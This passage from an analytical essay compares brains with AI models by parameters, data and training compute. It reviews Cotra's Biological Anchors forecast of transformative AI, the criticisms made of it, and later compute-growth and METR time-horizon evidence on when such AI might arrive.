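| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
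| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Adding parameters to Gopher without limit could have reduced its loss by only 0.05, because the loss due to limited data would have remained. A model with 10^14 parameters could therefore do worse than a much smaller one if its developers had too little data or computing power to train it well. An estimate of how many parameters match a brain is meaningful only if it also specifies the training.

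People learn from far less text than AI models do. Millidge calculated that someone who read 250 words a minute without a break for 80 years would get through about 10 billion words, less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's data. Byrnes also compares the computation used in training with the computation used in a year of work. The ratio is about 20 for a person who is a competent engineer at age 20, while the forecaster Holden Karnofsky estimated that it might be several hundred million for AI. Byrnes had no good explanation for the difference.

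Cannell uses the Chinchilla result to argue that the human brain is too large for the data it receives in a lifetime. Hoffmann and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of training compute, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 10^14 parameters would need 2 × 10^15 tokens, which would take the non-stop reader 16 million years to read.

One critic replied that the rule comes from language models and may not apply to brains, and that nobody knows how to convert a human's experience into tokens. The critic added that the rule is about how best to divide a computing budget between size and data. It does not imply that a larger brain is useless when data are scarce. Larger networks generally learn more from each example, as *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes, so an animal that can't get more data may still benefit from more synapses.

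The conversion problem is serious enough to reverse Cannell's conclusion. In an earlier table, he estimated that a person takes in about 10^16 bits by age 30, mostly through the eyes, and that the brain has a capacity of 10^15 bits. That is 10 bits of data for each bit of capacity, compared with about 5 for Chinchilla, so by this measure the brain isn't too large for its data. But much of what people see is repetitive. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* rejects such totals partly because blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems.

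That essay proposes a hypothesis, which it calls speculative, that brains generalise well because they learn in large steps and have vastly more connections than their data seem to require. Developers could test this by briefly training models with many trillions of parameters on small, carefully chosen datasets, making large adjustments at each step.

### Cannell's rule

Cannell had proposed a more general rule in 2022, which combines size with training:

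ability ∝ C × T

Here C is the amount of computation a brain or network performs at each step and T is the number of steps over which it learns. The product is the total training compute. The rule assumes that the system has a sensible amount of memory for its data and an efficient method of learning. Cannell calculated the product for 17 brains, parts of brains and AI systems, including these:

| System | Training compute (operations) |
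|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^19 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 |
| Human, to age 30 | 10^25 |

For the raven, he multiplied 2 × 10^12 synapses by 100 operations per second and by 10^8 seconds (about three years). The order of the animals is plausible, and the rule improves on a parameter count by including training.

However, where AI systems rank among the animals depends on a rough conversion. Cannell put the human brain at about 10^14 signals per second and counted each signal as 100 ordinary operations on a graphics chip. Without that factor, a human's total would be 10^23, less than GPT-3's, though few people would rank GPT-3 above a human in general ability.

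Elephants are also a problem for the rule. Estimates from grey-matter volume give the elephant's cortex about twice as many synapses as the human cortex, although Cannell thought elephants probably have fewer synapses than humans because they have fewer cortical neurons. On those estimates, a 30-year-old elephant would have about twice the training compute of a 30-year-old human. The rule could still put humans first if elephants stopped learning much earlier than humans, but older females seem to have guided their clans through drought, which suggests that elephants don't.

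Mistral Large 4, a current model, allows a rough test of the rule. Franzen reports that Mistral trained it for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip averaged 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a modest rate for this hardware, training took about 10^25 FLOP, as much as Cannell attributes to a human. The rule would then predict roughly human ability overall, which nobody claims for this model. Cannell could answer that compute only sets an upper limit on what a system can do and that new algorithms may still be necessary, as he said in 2022. That is sensible, but it makes the rule hard to refute, because any system that falls short may have the wrong algorithm.

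### Bees and image models

A better test would be to give an animal and a network the same task. In *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, guicost tried this by using published results to compare how well honeybees and an image model learn from very few examples.

In the 2004 bee experiment, each bee flew into a maze, saw a sample picture, and then chose among four more pictures, of which only the matching one led to sugar water. The experimenters trained the bees to find an identical picture, then tested whether they could find a different picture of the same kind of thing, such as another landscape or plant stem. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

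The image model, from 2019, chose among five categories after seeing one example of each, and was right 72.8% of the time. guicost estimated that the bees' 60% with four choices is equivalent to about 55% with five, so the model did better. But the bees' categories included two similar kinds of flower, and from where the bees made their choice, they saw the pictures at a resolution of only about 20 × 20 pixels.

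guicost estimated the bee's computation by applying Carlsmith's mechanistic method to a brain with a million neurons and a billion synapses. About a third of the brain seemed relevant, which gave 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s. At a guessed five seconds per choice, the total was 2 × 10^10 FLOP, about 1,000 times the roughly 2 × 10^7 FLOP the model needed per picture.

The comparison favours the model in several ways. Its developers had trained it for exactly this task, whereas the bees had to apply a matching rule in a new way. A bee's brain was also steering its flight, and a bee that wants to explore may fly to the wrong picture even if it recognises the right one. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah suggested allowing for these differences by assuming that an AI with human-level abilities would need about 20 times less computation than a brain, not 1,000 times less. Shah made clear that this figure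 is a guess. The calculation also leaves out the computation that went into training the model and into the evolution of the bee.

### What current abilities say about parity

If one parameter were equivalent to one synapse, current models would rank with small animals. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would match the number of synapses in about 11 g of grey matter at the average primate synapse density, which would place it with small monkeys such as the squirrel monkey. Mistral Large 4, with 1 trillion parameters, would rank with a rook. Yet K3 writes software and finished just behind the leading closed models of July 2026 on many benchmarks. Byrnes estimates that a program with fewer than 50 million parameters can play chess better than any human, while a honeybee has a billion synapses.

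So a model can match or exceed people at particular tasks with fewer parameters than a human has synapses. This doesn't settle whether it could match people at everything with fewer, and results from late 2026 don't point to one overall level of ability. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The next month, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, according to its *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). In research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

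These results came from different models, so they do not show that any one model has both the strength and the weakness. The contrast would still be strange in people, because someone who could make progress on hundreds of open problems in mathematics could probably also do a research assistant's job. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* describes a similar unevenness within single models, which can answer questions on more subjects than any person can but sometimes make elementary mistakes.

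Language models cannot be placed on a scale running from mouse to human, because they learn from human writing and can acquire advanced skills without first acquiring those of a mouse. An animal species that can do the harder tasks can usually do many of the easier ones, so one number can at least roughly summarise its ability. The remaining weaknesses of language models could come from too few parameters, or from unsuitable data or training methods. No developer has announced a model with 10^14 parameters, so there is no direct evidence of whether the weaknesses would disappear at that size.

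## The Biological Anchors forecast and how it fared

The best-known attempt to predict from brain figures when advanced AI will arrive is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defined as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the method treats computing power as a key bottleneck. It therefore estimates when transformative AI will arrive by estimating when someone will be able to afford enough computation to train it.

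### From a brain to a training run

Cotra started with an estimate of about 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain, close to Carlsmith's central figure. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP for each second of thought at human speed, because the AI designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than brains. Since large neural networks do a fairly predictable amount of arithmetic per parameter, she converted this figure to about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

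She then estimated the cost of training such a model. With her central values, the formula is:

training compute = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

Here F is the model's FLOP per second and P is its number of parameters. H is the effective horizon, which is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to measure how well the model did. The horizon is very short for predicting the next word but might be years for running a company. The last two factors give the number of periods of this length the model needs, which for 3 × 10^14 parameters is about 6.5 × 10^14. With a horizon of nine hours, the formula gives 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra combined wide ranges for the inputs instead of single values, and her median for that horizon was lower, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

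The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, and she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. People learn new skills quickly, but that ability may have evolved through selection over whole lifetimes. If so, training a model to learn as quickly could require very long horizons. But people might reward a model's good steps long before the final result is known, and skills learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones. She therefore made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons.

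Three other anchors use biology differently:

- The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s by 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, to get 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI models need far more data than people do.
- The genome anchor keeps the model at 10^16 FLOP/s but gives it only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome, and a horizon of 1 to 32 years.
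- The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed 10^21 animals alive at a time, each with the 10^4 FLOP/s of a tiny worm, over 10^16 seconds.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Network, short horizon (about 32 seconds) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Network, medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
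| Network, long horizon (about 1 year) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

These figures assume the algorithms of 2020. Later accounts give different figures. For example, Scott Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, puts the three network anchors at 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 FLOP. Cotra raised the lifetime median from its original 10^27 FLOP after largely ruling out amounts of compute that companies could already afford, since nobody had yet trained a transformative model.

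The first five rows all depend on the estimate of the human brain's FLOP/s, and together they have 80% of the weight. Cotra used other animals as a rough check. The framework implied that the AI models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which she thought was not obviously wrong. She also used it to explain why no model could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She guessed that this would take a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, and calculated that training one would cost about $200 million, more than the result was worth to anyone.

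### From a training run to a date

A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so the medium-horizon run would have cost $3 × 10^17, thousands of times the world's yearly output. Cotra expected three trends to make such a run affordable. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output.

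Combined, these rates mean that effective compute (computation adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it) grows 2.3- to 2.6-fold a year after 2025. In the model, the chance that enough compute would be affordable by 2050 was 46%. Cotra's own median for transformative AI was also 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, showed that the forecast depends heavily on these trends. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected the price of computation to halve only every 4.1 years and spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years. Putting their forecasts of several inputs into Cotra's model, with the anchors unchanged, moved the median from 2050 to about 2090.

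The superforecasters' figures soon proved too low. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but a run had already cost more by mid-2023. Even so, the exercise showed that people who agreed completely about the brain could disagree by 40 years about the date.

### Disputes over the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the resources evolution used to produce intelligence are a poor guide to what engineers will need, because they will work in a different way. He also expected new methods that would not be steady improvements on the old ones.

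Cotra had already accepted part of this criticism. She acknowledged that evolution used far larger populations than an engineer would need, and that survival is a noisy test of intelligence. She also calculated that training AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft, took less computation than all animals together performed in one second. If AI developers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons. She therefore used the evolution anchor mainly as a high estimate and gave it little weight.

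Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, defended the report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but thought the method could still bound when transformative AI might arrive. This is a better use of the evolution anchor than treating it as an estimate of how much computation AI will need. But limits of 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so they barely narrow the range of arrival dates unless computing power grows very quickly.

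*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* reports a different objection, from the economist David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020. He mainly criticized the draft for giving every anchor some weight. If the anchors were independent measurements of one quantity, combining them in the usual way would produce a single, narrower estimate somewhere in the middle. Cotra treated them as rival theories, of which at most one is right, so her distribution stayed very wide. That seems the better choice, because a short-horizon model and a long-horizon model would need different training, and an average of the two would not describe either one.

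The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the many anchors made it hard to see how few inputs mattered. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, someone will be able to afford almost any amount, including the amount evolution used. The forecast would then mostly follow from an assumption about chip prices. Nostalgebraist also mentioned in passing that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was based on a single paper about image classifiers.

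In his 2022 review, Alexander tested the model by changing the weights of the anchors, lowering the limit on spending tenfold, and making chip prices fall more slowly and algorithms improve faster, all at once. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This is limited reassurance, because the faster algorithms offset some of the other changes and the test could not show how much each one mattered. Alexander was also uneasy that four of the six anchors, despite their very different starting points, gave dates within 20 years of 2050, the date most other forecasters favoured.

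### Byrnes's defence of the lifetime anchor

Steven Byrnes thought Cotra gave the lowest anchor too little weight. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he assumed for the sake of argument that human intelligence comes from a learning method very different from today's neural networks, and that researchers will eventually discover and understand it. A program using that method should learn from about as much data as a person does. The amount of data current networks need would then be no reason to raise the estimate above 10^24 FLOP, which cost about $10 million in 2019.

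He also argued that Cotra's thousandfold adjustment partly counted the same inefficiency twice. She had defended it by noting that human technology often takes far more energy to make or run than its natural counterpart. But converting the brain's computation into FLOP/s already includes such a penalty. At 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s uses 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Another factor of 1,000 would raise the computer's power use to 200 megawatts.

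Byrnes put the true adjustment well below 1 because he expected programming the brain's methods directly to save computation. For example, one line of code using a sine function can produce the same regular rhythm as 30 neurons wired in a loop. He thought it plausible (a probability above about 25%) that training would cost less than $10 million and that developers would be ready to start it within ten years of discovering the method.

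Cotra's strongest objection to the lifetime anchor was that companies could already afford this much computation and had not produced transformative AI. Byrnes replied that companies cannot run an algorithm nobody has discovered. The reply is sound, but it removes most of the anchor's forecasting value. If transformative AI requires an undiscovered algorithm, its date depends on when someone discovers it, and the brain's FLOP/s can only help estimate how expensive the system will be afterwards.

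### What happened to the inputs

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model. In his version, AI speeds up AI research and attracts more investment as it improves. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the model predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do them all. It originally predicted full automation around 2040. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, John Crox updated the model in 2025 with data from Epoch AI.

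In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) used Crox's check to explain why Cotra's date now looked too late to him. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had assumed 3.6-fold. Cotra came fairly close on spending and chip prices. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which made training about three times as efficient each year, not the 1.3 times assumed. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

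Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source compared six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to match the first had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet work on it directly. Alexander points to later research showing that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as image classification. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn had predicted faster progress and put the most likely period for transformative AI at 2025 to 2040. He also thought the model understated the uncertainty because it used fixed values for chip prices and algorithmic progress instead of ranges.

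The table shows the effect of the error with a simple extrapolation. It starts with the 3 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and gives the date when effective compute would reach each anchor's median if growth never slowed.

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
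| Long horizon | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The later dates are probably too early, because Cotra expected growth to slow after 2025, and Crox expects computing power to grow more slowly once the largest data centres cost hundreds of billions of dollars each. But the first date in the last column fits what happened. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to use more than 10^26 FLOP. With algorithms improving threefold a year since mid-2020, 10^26 FLOP in early 2025 is equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, slightly more than the lifetime median. The economy did not start growing ten times as fast, so this is evidence against the lifetime anchor for current methods, though not against Byrnes's version of it.

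Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 once Epoch AI's growth rates replace the old ones. Crox puts actual growth at about 12-fold a year, compared with the roughly 2.5-fold Davidson assumed, but reports that correcting this moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also had to cut the compute required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

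The second change is based on Crox's estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Crox then used Davidson's assumptions to work out how much more compute full automation would take. Crox admits that the 2.5% share is hard to measure and calls this change the more debatable of the two. Faster algorithms explain much of Cotra's error, but the forecast of 2030 also depends on this uncertain estimate.

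The rate of algorithmic progress is still in dispute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that models become three times cheaper to develop each year, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for a factor of ten or more. The title of another analysis, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, gives a far higher figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* finds only small gains from some well-known improvements, with two- or threefold from mixture-of-experts designs and less than 1.5-fold in total from five smaller changes.

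### How much a wrong brain estimate matters

If effective compute grows g-fold a year, an error in the amount required shifts the date by:

shift in years = log(error) ÷ log(g)

A tenfold error therefore shifts the date by 1.8 years at 3.6-fold growth and by 1.0 year at 10.7-fold growth. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, covers four orders of magnitude. If training compute rises in proportion to the brain's FLOP/s, as it does under the lifetime and genome anchors, moving from one end of the range to the other shifts the date by about 7 years at the slower rate and 4 at the faster one.

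The network anchors are more sensitive to the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. If that estimate is ten times higher, the model does ten times as much arithmetic per second and has ten times as many parameters, which need more training data. By Cotra's formula, training compute rises by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63. The table also includes 2.5-fold growth, which is close to what Cotra assumed for the years after 2025.

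| Yearly growth in effective compute | Tenfold error in training compute | Carlsmith's range, lifetime and genome anchors | Carlsmith's range, network anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 10 years | 18 years |
| 3.6-fold | 1.8 years | 7 years | 13 years |
| 10.7-fold | 1.0 year | 4 years | 7 years |

Differences between species matter much less. If a forecaster mistakenly used a chimpanzee's brain and started with a third of the human FLOP/s, the date under the network anchors would be only 1.5 years too early at 3.6-fold growth and 0.8 years at 10.7-fold. Even a complete explanation of why humans are more capable than chimpanzees would barely change such a forecast if it only corrected brain size. It would matter far more if it showed that human abilities depend on a different way of learning, because these growth rates don't predict when researchers will find one.

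The calculation also shows that Karnofsky's limits are more useful when growth is fast. The 17 orders of magnitude between the computation in one human lifetime and in all of evolution would take 43 years to cover at 2.5-fold growth a year, but only 17 years at 10.7-fold. If growth slowed sharply before reaching the true requirement, though, even a small error in the brain estimate could make the date many years later than forecast.

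### What forecasters use in late 2026

Many forecasters now extrapolate from what AI systems can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. If the trend continued, they would reach a working month of 167 hours in about ten months and a working year of 2,000 hours in less than two years.

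This extrapolation needs no estimate of the brain, but it has a similar gap because someone still has to decide how long a horizon is enough. Half of the attempts at tasks of that length also fail. The tasks come mostly from software, so the trend is weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

METR's horizon also differs from Cotra's. Hers is how long a model goes without feedback in training, while METR's is how long a task the trained model can complete. Alexander compares the two directly and concludes that her short-horizon anchor is ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and yet is not transformative. But as Cotra pointed out, a model trained mainly on short tasks might still learn to do long ones, so METR's results don't show which of her anchors is right.

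Surveys give later dates than the trend might suggest. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published an outside panel's forecasts of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. This milestone differs from Cotra's, but the dates show that Alexander overstates his case when he says a forecast centred on the 2050s is no longer plausible. The survey did not require respondents to estimate the brain's computing power, though some may have had brain comparisons in mind.

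Brain data still play a small part in models such as Davidson's. According to Crox, Davidson used seven considerations to estimate how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them. One was how animal behaviour changes with brain size. The central estimate was six orders of magnitude, and Crox tried values from 4.5 to 8. At 10.7-fold annual growth, the lowest and highest values are about three and a half years apart.
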